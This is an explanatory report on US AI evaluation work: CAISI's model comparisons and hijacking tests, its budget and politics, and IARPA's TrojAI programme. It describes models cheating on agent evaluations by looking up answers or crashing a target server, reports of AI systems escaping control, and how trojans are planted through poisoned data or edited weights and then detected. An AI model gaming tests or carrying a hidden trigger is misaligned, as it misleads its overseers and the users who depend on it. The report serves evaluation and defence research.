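A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Staff find the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each of five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They then convert the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

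On this scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76 percent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
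|---|---|---|
| Performance tests | 13 benchmarks | Nine benchmarks in five subjects |
| Main measure of ability | Scores on separate benchmarks | One combined score, also given as a lag in months |
| Ability | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| Cost | An American model was 35 percent cheaper on average | DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks |
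| Hijacking and jailbreaks | Far more vulnerable than American models | Not reported |
| Propaganda | Four times as many misleading party narratives | Not reported |

The cost finding had reversed. V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but much less for input the system had already processed. That discount lowers the cost of running agents, which resend the same growing record to the model at every step.

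### Two more Chinese models in July 2026

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it, and rated it level with an OpenAI model released six months earlier. It was also harder to hijack than earlier Chinese models. CAISI staff tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked. They then used a program that wrote new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models they tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

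GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, such as helping with sabotage. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's software and stated no malicious purpose. A real attacker would have little reason to state one. Users can also remove the refusals from any open-weight model, so tests that rely on prompts alone understate how easy misuse would be.

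Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network with about 20 computers, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into completely. The attack has 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten tries.

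UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself once given initial access. But their simulated network had no defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. On a separate test of building browser attacks, Kimi K3 failed in all 41 tasks to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.

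Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on that browser test, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21 percent on the same benchmark earlier that month, so a difference of a few points between models may come from how staff ran the test.

### Are the comparisons fair?

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with models about eight months old. CAISI's figure depends partly on its choice of subjects. In science and mathematics, V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 and sometimes ahead. It fell behind mainly in hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. CAISI used only one test for hacking and one for abstract reasoning, and it estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. Those two tests made up two-fifths of the weight in the combined score. The combined score also hides V4 Pro's uneven results, because the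 formula assumes that a task is equally hard for every model of the same ability.

CAISI chose the benchmarks before seeing any results, so staff could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also included tests whose answers were not public, and V4 Pro did worse on those than its public scores would suggest. CAISI's eight-month figure is therefore probably a better guide than DeepSeek's figure to how the model handles unfamiliar work. However, outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check. The July table for GLM-5.2 had no test of abstract reasoning, so the combined scores in the two reports may not measure quite the same thing.

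The cost comparison depends even more on the baseline. CAISI excluded American models that were significantly weaker than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is a sensible way to find the closest competitor, but it leaves out the savings for a customer who would otherwise buy a more expensive American model. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, so a model that spends a lot of money on failed attempts would look cheaper than it is.

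By July 2026, CAISI was comparing the security of American models with their outer filters to that of Chinese models without them. The comparison is fair for a company that downloads a Chinese model and adds no protection, but it is less informative about someone using the Chinese developer's own app, which may have filters.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick made it harder to separate the first report's findings from trade policy by announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) includes his warning alongside the test results. CAISI's tests support a narrower claim, that a company should be wary of giving an easily hijacked agent access to its email, regardless of the model's country of origin, price or number of downloads.

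In its defence, the centre says it was following Lutnick's June 2025 instructions, and NIST also presented the evaluation as a response to the AI Action Plan. Propaganda can affect users too, although the risk depends on the language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English.

The later reports are some evidence against political interference, because CAISI published findings that did not help to sell American AI. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American competitor and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack.

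A more serious imbalance is that CAISI published the weaknesses of Chinese models in its own reports but usually told American developers about theirs in private. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) said that the centre had found security problems in both companies' systems, but left it to the companies to describe the repairs. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had given American and British testers access to Claude at several stages of development. Confidentiality encourages developers to share unreleased models and gives them time to fix flaws before attackers learn of them. It also means that readers who rely on CAISI's reports will know more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones.

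In a March 2026 contest, attackers hijacked all 13 frontier models tested. CAISI helped design the analysis, which found that the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models and that more capable models weren't always more secure.

### Research on testing itself

CAISI also studied why a score might be wrong. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) describes a search for cheating in the records of the centre's earlier tests. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how testers built it. Some models looked up the answers online. Others satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, for example by crashing a server that they were supposed to break into through a particular flaw.

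Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. It accounted for 0.3 percent of the records on Cybench and at least 4.8 percent on CVE-Bench. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. Its staff used an AI model to search the records and confirmed each successful case by hand, but they may have missed some.

Cheating may have slightly raised the American models' scores in the first DeepSeek comparison. GPT-5 was among the models that looked up Cybench answers, and Opus 4 was among those that got around the intended flaw on CVE-Bench. But the cheating rates in the study are probably too low to explain gaps of 30 points or more.

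Hamin and Edelman advised testers to read the records, close loopholes in tasks, and tell models clearly what they may do. They also wanted testers to agree on rules for each benchmark, such as whether a model can use the internet. The problem has continued with newer models, and UK AISI reported more cheating in July 2026.

NIST turned some of this experience into guidance. In January 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, from choosing a test to reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that these tests can't answer every question about a system, but recommends them for organisations with little time, money or expertise. The international network of testing institutes, NAAIMES (2026), left tests of agents out of its guidance in July 2026 and referred readers to NIST AI 800-2, among other sources.

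A second publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), covers the statistics of test results. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 chemistry questions correctly. This could mean that it scores 80 percent on those questions, or that it would score about 80 percent on chemistry questions like them. The second claim is much less certain, because a different hundred questions might have been harder. According to the publication, testers often don't make clear which they mean. Two models' scores can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions without providing enough evidence that one model is better at the subject.

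The researchers tried a statistical model related to the one behind CAISI's combined scores, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The statistical model estimates how hard each question is and separates differences in difficulty between questions from variation in a language model's answers to the same question. On two sets of reasoning tasks, the language models averaged about 83 percent, but their answers to individual questions were more consistent on one set than on the other, which matters to someone who needs a system to give the same answer every time. The method gives more precise estimates but relies on more assumptions about the data.

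For NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (March 2026), CAISI held three workshops and reviewed the literature to find out why organisations have trouble monitoring AI systems in use. The report divides monitoring into six subjects: whether a system still works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. Effects on society had otherwise almost disappeared from the centre's stated work. Experts told CAISI that methods for detecting deceptive behaviour were underexplored and that trusted guidelines were lacking.

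In July 2026 another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, opened a voluntary testing platform called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside experts submit a data set that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST scores them all in the same way. Developers can't train their models on the answers, as they can with public benchmarks. NIST (2026) chose image analysis for the first three tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tasks tests dangerous abilities or safeguards, so AITE's contribution to safety research so far is its method.

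### Security and standards for agents

On 8 January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). People had until 9 March to reply. The questions covered threats, technical controls, security testing methods, safeguards for deployed agents and research priorities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*.

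Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST CAISI Issues Request for Information on Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that CAISI's questions about security covered hackers and also agents that cause harm when nobody is attacking them, because they have the wrong goals or meet a target in a way their operators didn't intend.

In February the centre started the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says it wants people to adopt agents with confidence, and wants agents to act securely for their users and work with one another. The initiative has three parts, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026):

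- Help industry write standards for agents, and support American leadership in the international bodies that set them.
- Encourage open-source protocols, the shared rules that let agents exchange information.
- Pay attention to research on agent security and identity. An agent's identity matters because a bank, for example, needs to know whose agent is asking to move money and what the owner has allowed it to do.

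By late May, CAISI staff had analysed the replies to their January request. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to explain how to put those principles into practice, promote standards and help organisations share information. The draft catalogue of attacks and the October practices for responding to incidents, which both deal with agents, meet some of these requests, but they are voluntary guidance rather than finished technical standards.

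### The agreements of 2026

CAISI signed or announced five agreements in spring 2026. They cover three kinds of work:

- **Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (announced 5 May).** NIST described the same terms for all three companies. CAISI can test their models before and after release and do other research on their abilities and security. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. In Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company also offered its experience of running AI systems on a large scale to help improve testing methods.
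- **The General Services Administration (announced 18 March).** This agency buys goods and services for the rest of the government and runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI systems. Under NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two agencies develop ways to measure performance, security and usefulness in everyday government work. They plan guidelines for testing a system before an agency adopts it and tools for checking it afterwards.
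- **OpenMined (announced 27 March).** OpenMined is a non-profit that makes software for analysing data without handing it over. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) provides for research on tests in which the model, the data or the questions have to stay secret.

The OpenMined research could eventually help outsiders check CAISI's private benchmarks, which they can't do now. If the methods work, an independent group might run a hidden test on a company's model without seeing the questions or the weights.

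## The centre's budget, its leaders and the halt to its public reports

CAISI had a budget of about $10 million a year when it signed these agreements, no more than Congress had provided to start the AI Safety Institute in 2024. In April 2026, the president asked for a large increase. Two months later, White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models, which the increase was partly meant to fund.

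### Funding since 2024

For fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called it a "strong down payment", according to VentureBeat's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million* (2024). In July 2024 the institute received another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created to help agencies update their technology, as MeriTalk reported. NIST's director said in GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) that the money would speed up the development of tests. This was a one-time award, so it did not raise the institute's yearly budget.

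Biden's request for fiscal year 2025 included the extra $47.7 million for AI across NIST, but Congress passed a year-long stopgap instead. For fiscal year 2026, Trump proposed cutting NIST's total funding to $831.9 million, according to NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Congress provided $1.85 billion, much of it for local projects that members had chosen. Fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* records that Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026.

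In a statement accompanying the law, Congress said it wanted NIST to spend at least $55 million of the money on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million on CAISI. The $10 million was a ceiling, so NIST could give the centre less. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the statement.

The president requested $27 million for the centre for fiscal year 2027, which NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* describes as an existing $11 million plus an increase of about $16 million. The $11 million is probably the previous year's $10 million plus $947,000 that NIST added to its AI budget for rising costs, since those two sums and the increase total exactly $27 million. On those figures, the request would have multiplied the centre's funding by about two and a half. If the Institute for Progress was right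 that the 2026 figure was $15 million, the request would have nearly doubled the funding.

This was the only programme increase in a request that would have cut NIST's total by more than half. About $11 million was for rapid tests of American and foreign models. Another $5 million was for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029, compared with targets of four and five without it.

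In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reported that the House proposal would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the president wanted. That total does not show whether the centre would get its increase, and the Senate had not yet written its version. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, still put the centre's funding at $10 million a year.

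ABC News reports that the British government spends about eight times as much on its own institute, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million. The two institutes have tested several models together, so the American one can benefit from some of that spending. But British staff don't work on the tasks that only an American agency can do, such as helping federal departments choose AI systems.

### Staff

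NIST's budget lists 93 positions for all its AI work in fiscal year 2026, up from 81 the year before. Only some of these positions are at the centre, since it receives less than a fifth of the money.

The 2027 request would add 34 positions. Most are for scientists and engineers, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking, at salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. NIST expected to fill the posts gradually and budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. Their pay and benefits would take about $5 million of the $16 million increase. Most of the rest would go on research contracts, outside services, communications and equipment.

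In September 2026, when none of the centre's six teams was hiring, the new positions were still only a request.

### The House bill

No law had established the centre, so Lutnick could rename it and change its tasks by announcement. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a legal basis. The bill, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

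The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, twice what the centre was receiving but less than the president had requested for 2027. Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure, but not one that might endanger the bill later.

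Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He said the right number was unclear too. The limit could matter as much as the money, because the centre's work depends on people who understand both frontier models and a subject such as hacking or biology.

As of late June, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

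| Period | Money for the centre | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| July 2024 | $10 million | Single award from the Technology Modernization Fund |
| Fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| Fiscal year 2027 | $27 million | Requested by the president |
| Fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Authorization in the House bill |
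| Fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year | Amendment withdrawn |

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave security agencies the lead in testing AI models for hacking ability. Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computers. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and repair software flaws, and the Office of Management and Budget to look for existing grant money that could support research on using AI to detect such flaws.

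The section on frontier models gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do two things:

- **Create a classified benchmarking process.** The agencies are to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials.
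- **Design a voluntary framework with developers.** A company could ask whether a model it is building meets the definition. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The company and the government would choose together which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

If a company trained a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in banking software, government testers could try it first under the framework. Banks could then use it to repair their systems before the public gets it. But the company could also release the model without telling anyone, because the order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

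The order requires the agencies only to consult NIST and doesn't mention CAISI. This is a change from Biden's 2024 memorandum, which made the institute the main point of contact for voluntary testing. However, the order did not withdraw Lutnick's 2025 instructions, which had put CAISI in charge of unclassified tests, so in principle the NSA could run the classified tests while the centre continued with the rest.

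The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several weaknesses in the arrangement. Developers might decline to take part, the definition might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would also attract spies and criminals. The order provided no new money and left the agencies' technical roles vague.

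On 5 June Trump issued a second directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It says AI systems adopted for national security should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also directs the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to work with companies on securing AI technology and data centres. The Congressional Research Service suggests this work could include joint testing and research. Together, the two documents give agencies that usually work in secret a larger role in AI safety research.

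### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The centre would continue to test models and share results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article, which relied on unnamed sources.

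Some officials reportedly thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman did not address the halt directly but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The order does not ban publication, and in July the centre still published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and, with the British institute, its test of Kimi K3. In August members of Congress asked why reports on how safely AI systems performed had stopped, according to ABC News. The centre has since released guidance, including the October practices for responding to incidents and the November draft on measuring uplift, so the halt seems to cover reviews of particular models rather than all of the centre's research.

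The loss of the centre's reviews of Chinese models matters more than the loss of its reports on American ones. The centre had published no pre-release test of an American model since o1, and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had never promised the public any results. The halt also ends the chance that reports on American models might resume.

### Should the results be secret?

The reported reason for the halt was concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected organisations, which used it to look for flaws in software. The company released a public version with more safeguards in the same week as the Journal's article.

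A detailed public report could make misuse easier. If the centre announced that one model was much better than its rivals at attacking web browsers, criminals would know which model to jailbreak or steal. A list of the attacks that beat the model's safeguards would help them more. Some tests also draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and even a description of the questions might reveal what the government considers important. Companies might share fewer unreleased models if they expected the government to publish the models' faults.

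These are good reasons to withhold details but weaker reasons to withhold everything. CAISI already kept its private tasks and sensitive biology questions out of its reports. It could publish a model's overall score after the developer had fixed the worst flaws, just as security researchers often wait for a fix before publishing their findings on ordinary software. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos had also already made it obvious that the model was unusually good at hacking.

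Senator Budd, a Republican, argued for publication in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped companies avoid insecure Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

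This would still allow classified tests. It also supports publishing some results more than others. A business choosing an AI agent needs to know how easily an attacker can hijack it, but has little use for a model's score on building biological weapons.

The order has also drawn criticism from researchers outside government. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) thought few people would object to its individual cybersecurity measures. Her complaint, as her title indicates, was that the public could see little and would struggle to hold anyone responsible. Secrecy makes this problem worse in a voluntary system, because a company can ignore a serious warning from government testers and its customers may never learn of the warning.

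ABC News compared the situation with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison works for faults that harm a product's own users, such as an AI agent that leaks their files. It works less well for dangerous abilities, because a report on those could help someone misuse them, which isn't a risk with crash-test data.

Secrecy also makes the centre's mistakes harder to find. Readers of its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro could see how it had weighted the tests and question the result. Nobody outside the government can do the same with a classified benchmark unless the agencies choose to share it. The order directs agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but sets no minimum.

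### Changes of director

The centre had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns lost the job within days, and Chris Fall replaced him in April. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and later worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary.

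Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre. The Senate had confirmed him as director only in May, according to the House Science Committee, though NIST (2026) announced the confirmation in July. He came to NIST from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering. Raman had spent several weeks considering candidates for the permanent post, and Commerce officials expected to name someone within weeks of Fall's departure, but he was still acting head in November.

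As acting director, Raman can keep tests running, but he also has to manage an agency with more than 2,500 staff and a proposed budget cut of more than half. He took over while the White House was deciding how much of the centre's work to give to others, when the centre needed a full-time leader to argue its case.

### Super Intelligence

The centre's name changed again after Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. The order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. NIST's main web page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new term by the next day. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but kept the same six tasks.

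On the day he signed the order, Trump agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing" after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. The accord is voluntary, and in November ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its job is to put the accord into practice with six frontier developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and one of the force's four leaders, may let companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards. That body could overlap with CAISSI, which already helps industry develop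 voluntary standards. The force has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

### Reporting to the White House

The White House had been gaining influence over the centre since spring. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made AI decisions.

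In November, two former officials described what sounded like a looser arrangement, telling the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account describes a legal transfer, so the centre apparently remained formally part of NIST.

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could politicise judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. The worry has some basis, because Cairncross would be supervising people whose reports he reportedly helped to stop. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but the halt makes such a change harder to detect.

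Others think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, because the president's advisers are more likely to act on a warning before a model's release if they receive it directly than if it has to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department. The centre's role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models also requires it to work with the NSA and other agencies that Commerce does not control.

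The case for more money is weaker. Kratsios's office has a budget of only about $8 million, so Congress would have to provide any large increase. The president had requested $27 million before the reported plan to move staff, and OpenAI had called for more funding. Some members of Congress might be more willing to support the centre if the White House clearly valued it, but the members who asked in August about the missing reports may be reluctant to pay for tests whose results they can't see.

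## DARPA and IARPA programmes on robustness, assurance and hidden trojans

While CAISI tests models that companies have already built, DARPA and IARPA pay outside teams to invent ways of making models more reliable and harder to attack. They began this work years before the AI Safety Institute existed. In 2019 each agency announced a programme on how an enemy could fool or corrupt a model. IARPA's programme, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), has the fullest public record of how this kind of research works and what it can achieve.

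### How a programme works

A programme manager chooses a problem, issues a public call for proposals and oversees the winning teams, which the agencies call performers. For example, IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), a draft call for research on language models, required applicants to explain what they wanted to do, how people do it now, what was new about their approach, what difference success would make and how they would measure progress.

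IARPA planned to fund each BENGAL team for 12 months to show that its idea worked, with an optional second year to build a demonstration. Teams would be tested three times a year, and the first year's results would help IARPA decide which teams continued. Applicants had to set numerical targets and explain why those targets would be hard to reach. An independent team would check the results and confirm that people other than the inventors could install the software.

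A team funded by DARPA or IARPA may lose its second year of funding if it misses its targets, whereas a university researcher with an ordinary grant can often change direction when an idea fails. This creates a risk that teams will learn to pass the tests without solving the underlying problem. TrojAI's managers spent much of their effort guarding against this.

### How to plant a trojan

IARPA briefed possible applicants on TrojAI in February 2019, started the research in 2020 and extended it in 2022. IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists four main contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. Several universities worked with them. NIST, Sandia National Laboratories, the Software Engineering Institute and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the tests.

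IARPA was concerned about agencies that get a finished model from a supplier or a public website and can't check how it was trained. For example, a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians might contain a trojan that makes it treat anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the testers wouldn't know which patch to try.

Attackers usually plant a trojan by tampering with the training data. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a model that reads traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The trained model recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The attacker can later trigger the trojan by putting a yellow sticker on a real stop sign.

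An attacker may need only a few examples to plant a trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which tampering with 0.1 percent of a language model's initial training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training. Attackers with access to a finished model can also edit its weights directly, which in one study required only 15 normal examples and 15 altered ones.

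TrojAI's testers planted trojans in thousands of models. For the first image tests, they placed traffic signs on photographs of streets and added coloured shapes to the signs as triggers. They often put the same shape on other signs without changing the labels, so the model would misread only the chosen sign. In later tests, some triggers worked only in one position or colour, and others were filters that changed the colour of the whole picture. One trigger made a model overlook a single zebra but still detect the rest of the herd. In language models, the triggers were words or short phrases.

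### Building and scoring the tests

The testers built 19,264 models for TrojAI, about half of them with trojans. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to nine billion parameters. For most rounds, the testers divided the models into three groups. They published one for teams to develop their detectors on, kept a second secret for scoring, and held back a third to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second group through repeated attempts.

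Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on its own computers without an internet connection. Each detector estimated the probability that a given model contained a trojan. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, and teams outside the programme could enter.

At first, NIST scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The penalty for each model is −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. If a detector gives a clean model a 90 percent chance of being infected, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. At 99.9 percent it is about 6.9, though either answer would lead someone to reject the model. Teams responded by avoiding extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at finding trojans.

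NIST later switched to AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen infected model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a detector that ranks every infected model above every clean one gets 1.

### Inspecting the weights or reconstructing the trigger

The teams settled on two main ways of finding trojans. In weight analysis, a team looks for signs of tampering in the model's weights without running the model. ICSI's researchers calculated statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. They then trained a simpler program to recognise suspicious patterns, using models known to be clean or infected.

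Weight analysis is fast, but it works less well on large models. A small network has little spare capacity, so a trojan tends to alter its weights noticeably. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to the same hidden behaviour. Weight analysis is easier when the attacker has modified a well-known public model, because the tester can compare the two versions.

In trigger inversion, a team tries to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. For an image model, a program adds a faint pattern to many clean pictures and calculates how changing each pixel of the pattern would affect the answer. It adjusts the pattern step by step to push the model towards one wrong answer, then repeats the process for others. If a small pattern makes the model give the same wrong answer on almost every picture, the model may contain a trojan.

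Language is harder to search this way because a program can't change a word gradually. Purdue University researchers therefore developed BAIT, which looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to reply with a particular sentence whenever the prompt contains a secret phrase. The model learns a strong link from each word of that sentence to the next. If a tester supplies the first word after a harmless prompt, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the secret phrase. BAIT tries every possible first word and looks for continuations that are suspiciously likely.

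The table compares the AUC scores that Reese and colleagues list for ICSI's weight analysis with the best scores they list for trigger inversion.

| Test | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
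| Language models, 2024 | Not listed | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion was much better at finding trojans in object detectors, which are larger and more complicated than most of the other models. Neither method did well on the network traffic classifiers, which were fairly small image-style networks, so size alone does not explain why some trojans are hard to find.

The perfect score on language models is less impressive than it looks, because the secret group for that test had only 12 models and the attackers' chosen outputs were fixed sentences, which are what BAIT is designed to detect. A trojan that made a model write insecure code in many different ways would be harder to find with this method. The Purdue team also tested BAIT on 125 language models, most of which it had prepared itself, and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

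### What the teams could and could not do

Reese and colleagues concluded that trojans can be hidden in almost any kind of AI model and that detection is feasible but hard to generalise. A method that worked on images often needed substantial changes to work on text, and detectors were sensitive to details such as how long the testers had trained a model. The best teams got better at building detectors that generalised. In the early image rounds, for example, some later detectors also worked on models from previous rounds.

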